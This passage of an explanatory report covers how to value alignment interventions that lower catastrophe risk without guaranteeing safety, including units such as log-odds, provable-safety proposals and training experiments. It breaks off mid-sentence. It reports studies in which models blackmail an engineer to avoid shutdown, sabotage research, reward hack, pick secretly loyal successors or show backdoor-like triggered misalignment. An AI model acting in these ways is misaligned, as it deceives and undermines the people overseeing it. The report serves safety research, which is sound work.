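# How to value alignment interventions that lower risk without guaranteeing safety

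## What it means to lower a risk without a guarantee

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, including in new situations and when nobody is watching. It grew out of the worry that a very capable system with the wrong aims could do irreparable harm. Almost none of this work guarantees safety. A researcher who finds a better way to train a model will normally say that it makes a disaster somewhat less likely, but not that it rules one out. The people who fund the work, do it or rely on it therefore face the awkward problem of deciding how much that reduction in risk is worth.

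Suppose a funder has $10 million and can pay for one of three teams, none of which claims to solve alignment. The first wants to develop a training method that makes models less inclined to deceive their supervisors. The second works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and wants to build a tool that detects when a model is hiding something. The third wants to study generalisation, meaning how the things a model learns in training carry over to situations that training did not include. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist at OpenAI, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

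### The terms she needs

"Alignment" has several meanings. Pachocki uses it to mean getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He splits it into goal alignment (whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has) and value alignment (whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when someone is trying to trip it up). OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counts any behaviour that is out of line with the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent as misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to cases where the system *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent, though it defines "knowingly" very broadly. In the paper's example, an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the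 line needs maintenance. DeepMind classes this as a mistake, but under OpenAI's definition it could well be misalignment. A funder who wants to "reduce misalignment" therefore needs to know which definition an intervention is using.

"Catastrophe" is no better defined. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, which is adequate as a working definition of catastrophe. OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks for managing such risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

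An intervention is anything someone does to change the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as a research project, a safeguard, a rule or a delay. An odds-shifting intervention plausibly lowers the probability of a catastrophe but does not guarantee that none will happen. The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe in the counterfactual, the world where nobody carries out the intervention. The counterfactual is easy to get wrong because other people keep working in it. If $10 million funds an interpretability tool that a big lab would have built by next spring anyway, the money has bought access to the tool a few months earlier.

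Probability here has to mean degree of belief, because AI catastrophes have no track record from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten, and an equally well-informed colleague may say 2% or 50%.

With those pieces the funder can do a small calculation (the numbers are invented). She puts the baseline risk at 10%. She gives the training method a 20% chance of working and of reaching the developers who matter, in which case the risk falls to 9%. She also sees a 5% chance that it backfires by teaching models to hide their deception better, and then the risk rises to 11%. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

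0.20 × 1 percentage point − 0.05 × 1 percentage point = 0.15 percentage points

That is 15 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the grant saves 1.5 million lives in expectation, at under seven dollars each. A price that low should make her suspicious of her inputs and make her wonder how she could ever check them. If history could run 10,000 times, about 1,000 runs would end in catastrophe without the grant and about 985 with it, but she will see only one run, so she can't observe that difference.

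### One solution, or many partial protections

People in the field tend to think about alignment in one of two ways. Some see it as a problem with a solution. In their view, everyone is in danger until somebody finds the solution, the danger is over afterwards, and work that doesn't lead there is mostly wasted. Others think safety accumulates without any point at which the danger is over. It comes from training methods that work most of the time, monitors that catch part of what training missed, security that makes models harder to steal, and standards that slow down the careless.

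The argument for accumulating partial measures starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Alignment might be easy enough that things go well even if people are careless, or so hard that no available measure would help. There are also cases in between where an ordinary, imperfect measure makes the difference, and nobody knows enough to rule them out. The value of such a measure depends heavily on how likely a person thinks those cases are. Someone who gives them a 40% probability will value the same training method twenty times as highly as someone who gives them 2%, even if the two agree about every experiment anyone has run on it. People at the low end usually expect AI systems to outgrow their supervisors so fast that nobody can practise on weaker ones first. If they are right, the partial measures will fail together, and only extra time or a real breakthrough is worth pursuing.

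In theory, the closest thing to a dependable solution is Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals for systems that come with mathematical safety guarantees. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains, the powerful AI in these designs can affect the world only after its outputs go through three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect their surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that a proposed output meets the specification, within certain bounds. The appeal is that a proof can cover every situation in the model, while testers can try only a small share of the situations a system will meet.

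### What a proof leaves open

Suppose it works. There is still risk left over.

The proof is about the model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Defenders of the approach accept this, but reply that a model can be vague as long as it is never false. It doesn't have to predict that the temperature will be 43 degrees if it can correctly predict that it will stay below 50. They would also add a runtime monitor, which watches for observations the model did not predict and hands control to a more cautious backup. Such surprises are routine. In an article on world models for autonomous systems, the University of York lists poor visibility, falling sensor confidence and unexpected road conditions among the things that can undermine a system's safety assumptions during use. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who had attended the workshop behind the original proposal,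 objected that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but less fair to the method, since a proof that holds whenever the model holds is still worth having.

The specification can also be too narrow. An engineer might prove that the AI in charge of the power grid will never overload a line, but the proof doesn't cover the messages that the AI sends to the grid's operators. The AI could talk an operator into switching off a safeguard, and the proof would still hold. Another commenter raised this problem and asked how anyone would write a specification that keeps an AI from exploiting human psychology. The post's general answer on specifications is that they rule out dangerous states in one particular setting rather than trying to capture all human preferences, and that other people can read and criticise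 them. That should help people find gaps sooner, but it doesn't assure them that they have found them all.

Hardly anyone may use the safe system, though. Suppose the proof reduces the risk from a verified system to zero, and 30% of the AI use that matters moves to that system. If risk is proportional to use, a baseline risk of 10% falls to 7%. A training method without a proof that removes only 40% of the risk, but that every developer adopts, lowers the same baseline to 6%. So it matters how much economically valuable work formal verification could cover, which the same commenter wanted estimated.

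Timing also matters. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they found it unclear whether approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready by then. They chose what they call an "anytime" approach, built mostly from measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already train models.

Defenders of provable safety would object to little of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* claims that the approach deserves serious investment as part of a portfolio, not that it will definitely succeed or solve all of AI risk. So a grant for provable safety also shifts the odds, and the funder can list it with the other three interventions.

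### How the developers describe their own work

The big AI companies openly rely on combining safeguards. OpenAI thinks it likely that no single intervention will be the solution. It borrows defence in depth from aerospace and nuclear power, which means layering safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and further protections when the public gets it. DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence. Shah and colleagues first try to train an aligned model, then plan as if they had failed, restricting the model's access and monitoring its actions as they would for an untrusted insider.

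Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and probably won't be one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, then, checking whether an alignment technique has worked is arguably more important than the technique itself. OpenAI has mainly bet on doing this by reading the model's written-out reasoning, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less.

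Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. In Part 2, he also announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces that passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

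In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) objects that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. The complaint is partly fair, because "very small" could mean 1% or one in a million, and a six-week delay looks very different depending on which. But Amodei and Lifland both treat the risk as something people can raise or lower, and they disagree about how far and what sacrifices that would require.

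### Three questions that people run together

People often confuse three questions about an intervention, even though their answers can differ: whether it lowers the risk at all, whether it is the best use of the next dollar, and whether the system is now safe enough.

The funder estimates that the training method would lower risk by 15 basis points. If she expects the interpretability tool to lower it by 25 for the same money, she should fund the tool instead, even though the training method would help. If a second donor makes it possible to fund both and their effects simply add, the risk falls from 10% to 9.6%, which is still far more than people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

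Each claim also needs different evidence. Showing that a technique helps requires measuring its effect. As OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) puts it, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Choosing where the next dollar goes requires comparing everything it could buy, after counting what other funders already pay for. This comparison gives the dollar's marginal value, which can be low even in a field whose average project has been excellent. Deciding whether a system is "safe enough" requires a threshold for the remaining risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which implies that somebody has to decide what is acceptable. The usual proposal is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, though OpenAI's *Towards safety cases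 for frontier AI training* treats that as an "aspirational north star" for now.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A funder can't learn from this decision about one model which of OpenAI's safety methods work, because a method may have made the model much safer without bringing it up to the bar. Nor does an improvement in alignment show that a model is safe. Pachocki reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he says in the same essay that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed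 for much longer.

Critics of valuing interventions by how much they lower risk object that a catastrophe happens once or never, so nobody can check whether an intervention made it less likely. They add that if the probabilities are guesses, ranking projects by them only makes the funder's existing preferences look rigorous.

The rest of this report starts with the unit of measurement, because percentage points, relative risk and log-odds (a logarithmic scale for probability) can rank the same two projects differently. It then covers experiments that show whether a technique changes what a model does, and how to get from those results to risk removed per dollar, which involves much more guesswork. Because such estimates are noisy and some interventions do harm, discounting and backfire come before combining several safeguards. After that come "safe enough" and the safety case, followed by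 critics' arguments about whether anyone can test a claim about shifted odds. The answer affects how far the funder should trust her own numbers when she divides the $10 million.

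## Choosing a unit: percentage points, relative risk or odds

The funder asks each of her three teams for a forecast, and finds that they disagree about how dangerous AI is in the first place. The training team puts the baseline risk at 50% and thinks success would bring it down to 40%. The interpretability team is more relaxed and expects to get from 2% to 0.5%. The generalisation team is close to despair and hopes to get from 95% to 88%. (These numbers are invented, and much too big for $10 million, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

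Subtracting the risk after an intervention from the risk before it gives the improvement in percentage points. Dividing that difference by the original risk gives the relative risk reduction. A third option is to compare the odds before and after, where odds are the chance that the catastrophe happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, p/(1−p). A risk of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each halving of the odds is a reduction of one bit.

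| Team | Risk before and after | Percentage points removed | Share of the risk removed | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% → 40% | 10 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Interpretability | 2% → 0.5% | 1.5 | 75% | 2.02 |
| Generalisation | 95% → 88% | 7 | 7% | 1.37 |

Each unit puts the teams in a different order. The training team wins on percentage points and comes last on bits.

This can happen only because the teams' baselines differ, as baselines usually do in AI safety. If all three teams started from 10%, the team that got the risk lowest would rank first in every column.

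The size of a relative change depends on whether we count deaths or survivals. The generalisation team cuts the risk from 95% to 88%, a relative reduction of only about 7%, but this more than doubles the chance of survival, from 5% to 12%. Odds avoid this problem because halving the odds of catastrophe always doubles the odds of survival.

### How much a bit is worth

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and mathematicians usually take the natural logarithm, in which one bit is about 0.69. If L is the log-odds, then p = 1/(1 + e^−L), and the slope of that curve is p(1−p). So a small change d in log-odds changes the probability by about

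p(1−p) × d

The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at a baseline of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. The same small change in log-odds therefore moves the probability about 25 times as far at 50% as at 1% or 99%. The formula is inexact for a change as large as one bit (at 99% it gives 0.7 points, but the true figure is 1.0), so this table gives the exact results of halving the odds.

| Baseline risk | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Points removed |
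|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 198 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 49.5 to 1 | 98.0% | 1.0 |

When the baseline risk is low, halving the odds is almost the same as halving the risk, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 2% can use whichever is more convenient. The choice starts to matter only for people with higher estimates.

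### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known proposal to measure alignment work in log-odds is the "Death With Dignity" strategy, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced on 1 April 2022. He thought humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die. Percentage points are a poor unit for anyone who believes that, because "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", a line quoted in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022).

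Yudkowsky suggested that people try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a minuscule chance of survival adds one bit, even if the chance stays minuscule. He described humanity as stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", the S-shaped curve that relates effort to the probability of success. The phrase appeared earlier in the title of MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Plotted in log-odds, the curve becomes a straight line, so effort at the bottom raises the log-odds as much as the same effort in the middle.

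Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he meant it. Ladish had heard him say nearly all of it on other days, and thought the "announcement" was at most the only part that was a joke.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, replied that he disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its wording. But he liked the unit because it lets people with very different views of the danger talk to each other about progress.

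In his example, Yudkowsky puts the risk at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%. Researchers then make a big breakthrough in working out what a model knows when it doesn't think in human concepts. Christiano's risk might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In percentage points they disagree by a factor of ten about what the breakthrough achieved, and in relative risk by a factor of fifty. In bits they hardly disagree at all:

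- From 20% to 10%, the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/9, a factor of 2.25, or 1.17 bits.
- From 99% to 98%, the odds fall from 99 to 49, a factor of 2.02, or 1.01 bits.

So they can agree that the breakthrough was worth about a bit, and save their argument for how much trouble humanity was in beforehand.

One reader doubted that the logarithms were useful, since nobody's estimates were rigorous enough to need them. Another replied with the example of a combination lock. Learning the first digit provides 3.3 bits of information however many dials the lock has, because that dial had ten possibilities. Two people can therefore agree on how much they have learned even if they disagree about how long the lock will take to open.

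### Where the constant comes from

The example works because of the numbers Christiano chose, so it doesn't show why the same research should be worth about the same number of bits to an optimist and a pessimist.

Someone in the same discussion offered a model that would explain it. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research is above some threshold t. Nobody can predict exactly how good the research will turn out to be, so its quality is an average m plus some luck, and the luck follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one) with spread s. The probability that quality ends up above the threshold is then

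P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m−t)/s)

and taking the log-odds of both sides gives

log-odds of success = (m − t)/s

If extra work raises the average quality by one unit, the log-odds go up by 1/s, whatever the threshold is. An optimist who thinks the threshold is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high will therefore agree about how much the work contributed. The algebra is the same if the quality is known and the threshold is uncertain, provided that uncertainty is logistic.

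The optimist and the pessimist do have to agree about the spread, s. If the pessimist's spread is twice as wide as the optimist's, the same work is worth half as many bits to the pessimist.

Treating alignment as a contest leads to a similar result. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes a standard model of games such as chess, in which each player puts tickets into a hat in proportion to their ability and a random draw picks the winner. A player who doubles their tickets doubles their odds of winning against any opponent. If alignment is a contest between the researchers and the difficulty of the problem, then each doubling of the researchers' ability doubles their odds of success, a gain of one bit. Chess players' ratings can be estimated from many games, but there are no past games from which to estimate the researchers' ability relative to the problem's difficulty.

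### When a bit isn't constant

Suppose that alignment consists of several separate problems, and that researchers have to solve all of them. Each has a 50% chance of being solved, independently of the others, and a project raises one of those chances to 75%. This multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.5, however many other problems there are. But in bits, the project is worth 1.58 if that was the only problem, 0.85 if there was one other, and 0.59 if there were nine others. A pessimist who sees ten problems would therefore credit the project with little more than a third as many bits as an optimist who sees one. The combination lock has the same structure. It seems to support log-odds only because the chance of guessing the combination is so small that odds and probability are nearly the same.

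An intervention can also cut everyone's risk by the same proportion but change their odds by different amounts. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) argues that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several could be enough. A new approach with a 50% chance of being enough, independently of everything else, would halve everyone's estimate of the risk. Someone at 20% would go to 10%, a gain of 1.17 bits, while someone at 99% would go to 49.5%, a gain of more than 6.5 bits. In practice, the person at 99% won't accept the independence assumption, because they usually expect all the approaches to fail together.

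The logistic distribution is also just an assumption. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from a similar threshold, where a problem is solved once total spending reaches some level and not before, but uses a different shape. If people can't guess even the order of magnitude of that level, it suggests treating each doubling of spending as equally likely to contain the answer, between a lowest plausible level x and a highest plausible level y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

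log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If x is $10 million and y is $10 billion, each doubling adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, so percentage points are a constant unit here and bits of log-odds aren't. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance is worth 1.17 bits, while going from 50% to 60% is worth half that.

The same piece also considers a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve that suits somebody with no idea of the problem's scale. Each doubling then removes a fixed share of the remaining chance of failure, so the relative risk per doubling is constant. The Global Priorities Project acknowledges that such models assume the problem can be solved, and that they go wrong if there is a slow method that everybody knows will work at a certain price.

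Nobody has the evidence to choose between these shapes for alignment. Log-odds are still a sensible convention for comparing estimates, and over small differences in baseline it hardly matters which shape is right. But the funder shouldn't convert a team's estimate at a 95% baseline to bits, apply the bits to her own 10%, and treat the result as a finding. For the generalisation team, this procedure would turn a drop from 95% to 88% into a drop from 10% to 4.1%. That may be right, but the team never studied a world in which the risk was 10%, and the conversion relies entirely on the assumption that an intervention shifts the log-odds by the same number of bits at every baseline.

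### Why decisions still need probabilities

Christiano and Yudkowsky can agree on the size of the breakthrough in bits and still disagree about how much money to spend on it. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, Christiano's fall from 20% to 10% saves 100 million lives in expectation, and Yudkowsky's fall from 99% to 98% saves 10 million. If the alternative were funding something unrelated, such as malaria nets, Christiano should be willing to pay ten times as much for the breakthrough as Yudkowsky. Its value depends on the change in probability because people care about whether the catastrophe happens.

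Maximising average log-odds would also lead to some strange choices. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss that leads to either a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The coin toss is better because it gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall, but a log-odds maximiser would turn it down because its average log-odds are those of a 0.32% chance. Such a person would also sometimes refuse free information. Before they see how the coin landed, their score is the log-odds of a 0.55% chance, and looking would lower it, on average, to the log-odds of a 0.32% chance.

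Yudkowsky answered that people should play for log-odds in the short term and absolute probability in the long run. He compared this to gambling with a limited bankroll, where someone who expects many more bets should think in fractions of the bankroll and shouldn't stake all of it on a 51% chance of doubling it. Using log-odds makes sense as a rule of thumb for someone who can't see a route to victory and wants to be in a better position if one appears, but that doesn't show that log-odds are valuable in themselves.

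The funder can ask every team for the probability of harm before and after its intervention, instead of a single figure such as "halves the risk". She can then calculate the risk reduction in any unit, as well as the price per percentage point that she will eventually need.

### The averaging trap

Even with the right unit, she can go wrong if she is unsure of the baseline. Suppose she thinks alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or very hard, with a 90% risk. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 50%. A project halves the odds in either case. According to the table, halving the odds at 50% removes 16.7 percentage points, so she wrongly writes down 16.7.

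Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% risk of failure, or hard, with a 90% risk. An intervention worth one bit halves the odds of failure. If alignment is easy, the risk falls from 10% to 5.3%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. If it's hard, the risk falls from 90% to 81.8%, a gain of 8.2 points. The expected gain is the average of the two, about 6.5 points. Using the average risk of 50% instead would give a gain of 16.7 points, which is too high because she doesn't think the risk is 50% in either case.

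Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the general rule. For a small shift in log-odds, the expected gain is proportional to

p̄(1−p̄) − variance

where p̄ is the average probability and the variance measures how far the possible baselines are spread around it. This follows from averaging p(1−p) over the possible baselines instead of calculating it once at the average. With baselines of 10% and 90%, it comes to 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, only 36% of what she would get if she were sure of 50%. More spread always means less expected gain, as long as the average and the size of the push stay the same.

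Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with a city council vote. In one version the councillors are undecided. In the other they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. The odds are even in both versions, but lobbying councillors is only likely to change the result in the first. The piece applies the idea mainly to whether a civilisation that survives goes on to have a very good future, and the author's best guess is that the correction there cuts the expected gain by about 60%. The author guesses that the correction for survival is smaller, partly because people have more evidence about survival. Nuclear near misses, for instance, make it hard to believe that survival was always guaranteed.

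Forethought acknowledges some of the model's limits. The model assumes that the same effort shifts the log-odds equally in every world, but a campaigner who can talk to the mayor has a much better option than the formula suggests. It also needs an "objective" chance for each world, which Forethought pictures as the fraction of good outcomes if many nearly identical copies of civilisation ran forward from today. This chance is hard to define because it depends on which facts are held fixed. If the funder imagines knowing every fact, the chances might all go to 0 or 1, and then no small push would seem to matter. She therefore has to decide which facts to treat as settled, and it is reasonable to include whether alignment is easy or hard and leave finer details uncertain.

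### Planning for convenient worlds

Since effort does most in the middle, it's tempting to assume that the world is in the middle. There is a legitimate version of this. Suppose the funder gives a one-third chance each to baselines of 1%, 50% and 99%. A project that halves the odds in all three removes 6 points on average, and 92% of that comes from the 50% world. She can reasonably care most about how her projects perform there. But if she forgets about the other two worlds, she'll expect 16.7 points and overvalue everything she funds nearly threefold. (How to spread money between easy and hard worlds is a question for the budget.)

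Worse still, people under stress tend to assume that some convenient fact is true, on the grounds that everyone is dead anyway if it isn't. Yudkowsky complained that nobody does this only once. Someone who makes five such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Christiano agrees, and says that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people will probably have guessed wrong about what would make it easy. He recommends maximising log-odds as a more robust way to benefit from unpredictable lucky breaks.

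Ladish accepts the log-odds goal too, but thinks "dying with dignity" is a terrible name for it. To most people the phrase means a terminally ill patient choosing to end their life, and it suggests giving up. He knew of a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. His alternative, "playing to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plans as if one of them will turn up. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset.

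Several commenters thought the new name made the old mistake easier. Unlike a Magic player, who knows what is in the deck, nobody knows all the ways humanity could survive AI. Someone who plays only to the outs they can think of may destroy others they never noticed, and it's much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish called this a legitimate concern. He had already warned against betting on one clever scheme, and said that people with no real outs should spend their time looking for some. Another commenter defended "dignity" on practical grounds, because people may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified when every plan rounds to a 0% chance of survival.

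How much the choice of unit matters depends on where humanity is on the curve. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* argues that "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that things could still go many different ways, which is when extra effort is most valuable. If he is right, the funder doesn't need a special unit to stay motivated, because a good project will make a noticeable difference in percentage points.

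## Measuring whether a technique changes a model's behaviour

A team can show the funder how a technique changes a model's behaviour, but not that it lowers the risk of catastrophe, whichever unit she uses. The team gives one model the new training, leaves another as it was, puts both through the same test and counts how often each misbehaves. The result is the difference between the two rates. It is somewhat uncertain, because another set of questions or another training run would have given slightly different numbers.

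### Texts about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion that models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AI that misbehaves. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text plus about 1% of invented articles, papers and stories in which an AI makes the right high-stakes choice. The researchers then gave both models short scenarios with two options, such as building a successor that shares its developers' goals or one that is secretly loyal to the model itself. The first model picked the bad option 45% of the time, and the other did so 9% of the time.

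These rates come from 2,671 questions. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / n]

which is 1.1 percentage points here. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the fall is 36 points, give or take 2. Luck in the choice of questions can't explain an effect that big. But the interval leaves out luck in the training. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the team could afford only one of each kind.

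The invented texts described the same scenarios as the questions, with about 2,800 texts for each one, so the treated model could have just learned the answers. To check, the team tried 1,503 questions on which it had written no texts, and the rate of picking the bad option still fell from 40% to 6%. The gap also remained after the usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary assistant picked the bad option 34% of the time and the treated one 9%.

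The models were tested on choosing the better of two written options, which is very different from behaving well with real tools over a long task. They were too weak to attempt tasks of that kind. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers now use heavily to make models reason.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, fills some of those gaps. The researchers took a bigger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, and trained one copy on some of the texts about well-behaved AI, a second on texts about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. On the two-option questions, the copies came out in the expected order, though closer together. On realistic chat tests, the good and bad texts mostly had similar effects, and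 both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. When the models had to act on their own, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three didn't differ significantly on average.

That result is disappointing, but it isn't a refutation, because OpenAI added the texts only at a late stage, used far fewer of them, and tried only one style of text. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different OpenAI method, which directly rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios, did carry over to areas outside its training.

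### Training on the test

In one fictional test of Anthropic's Claude models, a model reads company emails revealing that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop this behaviour, using Claude Sonnet 4 and averaging results across three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

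After training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar trap and behaves well, the model still misbehaved 15% of the time, down from 22%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement.

The last two methods had similar test scores, but training on near-copies of the test can lower the score without doing much for behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't. Such training can also do harm by spoiling a test that might have revealed the problem. The advice conversations looked very different from the traps, so their success is better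 evidence of a general change. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5. The production models improved, but Anthropic changed other parts of their training at the same time, so it isn't possible to tell how much each technique contributed. Kutasov and colleagues say that the techniques wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that their tests can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations.

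Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, still helped after a round of reinforcement learning. But that round trained the model to be harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether contrary training could undo a technique's effect. The researchers used models that had been trained on many documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships by following a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. They then taught one model the dispatcher's job with 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, trained the same way but with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, followed the charter only 13% of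 the time. In conversation, the second model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as the first, so a test based only on conversation would have missed the change.

The dispatcher's world is artificial, and developers may use better versions of the technique. But 2% is a small figure, and real training data contains many accidental rewards for the wrong behaviour.

### Inoculation prompting

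Some techniques are designed to work with flawed training data. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, as when a programmer writes code that passes the visible tests and does nothing else. A model trained on such examples will usually pick up the habit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to each training example asking for the cheat, which makes the model less likely to learn to cheat by default. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, these models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same examples without the instruction.

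The researchers found similar benefits in three other settings, including flattery and toxic replies, and repeated nearly every experiment at least five times. But they used small models and no reinforcement learning, and the wording mattered a lot. For one task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked well, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

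A bigger problem is that inoculated models can still show the unwanted behaviour when the inoculating instruction is in the prompt, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a few innocuous-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculating instruction back in the prompt. Some models also reacted to an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

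The same thing happened with other fixes. When 20% of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was harmless, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a *fishing* trip were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues still think such fixes can be worthwhile, since they often lower the rate even when the trigger is present. But the rate of misbehaviour depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a clean result on the usual prompts may be weak evidence about others. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* applied a related idea earlier in training.

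In that 2026 paper, misaligned answers fell from 49% to 21% on the kind of question the model was trained on, and from 41% to 17% on other kinds. This is a real improvement, but a lot of misalignment remains.

### How many trials it takes

All these experiments measured fairly common behaviour. The behaviour that worries the funder most is rare, so measuring it takes far more trials.

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 100 clean trials are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of 3%, and 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. If users sent the model a billion similar requests a day, a 0.1% rate would mean a million failures a day.

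Showing that a technique made a rare behaviour rarer is harder still. By the usual standards, an experimenter accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Each of the two models then needs about

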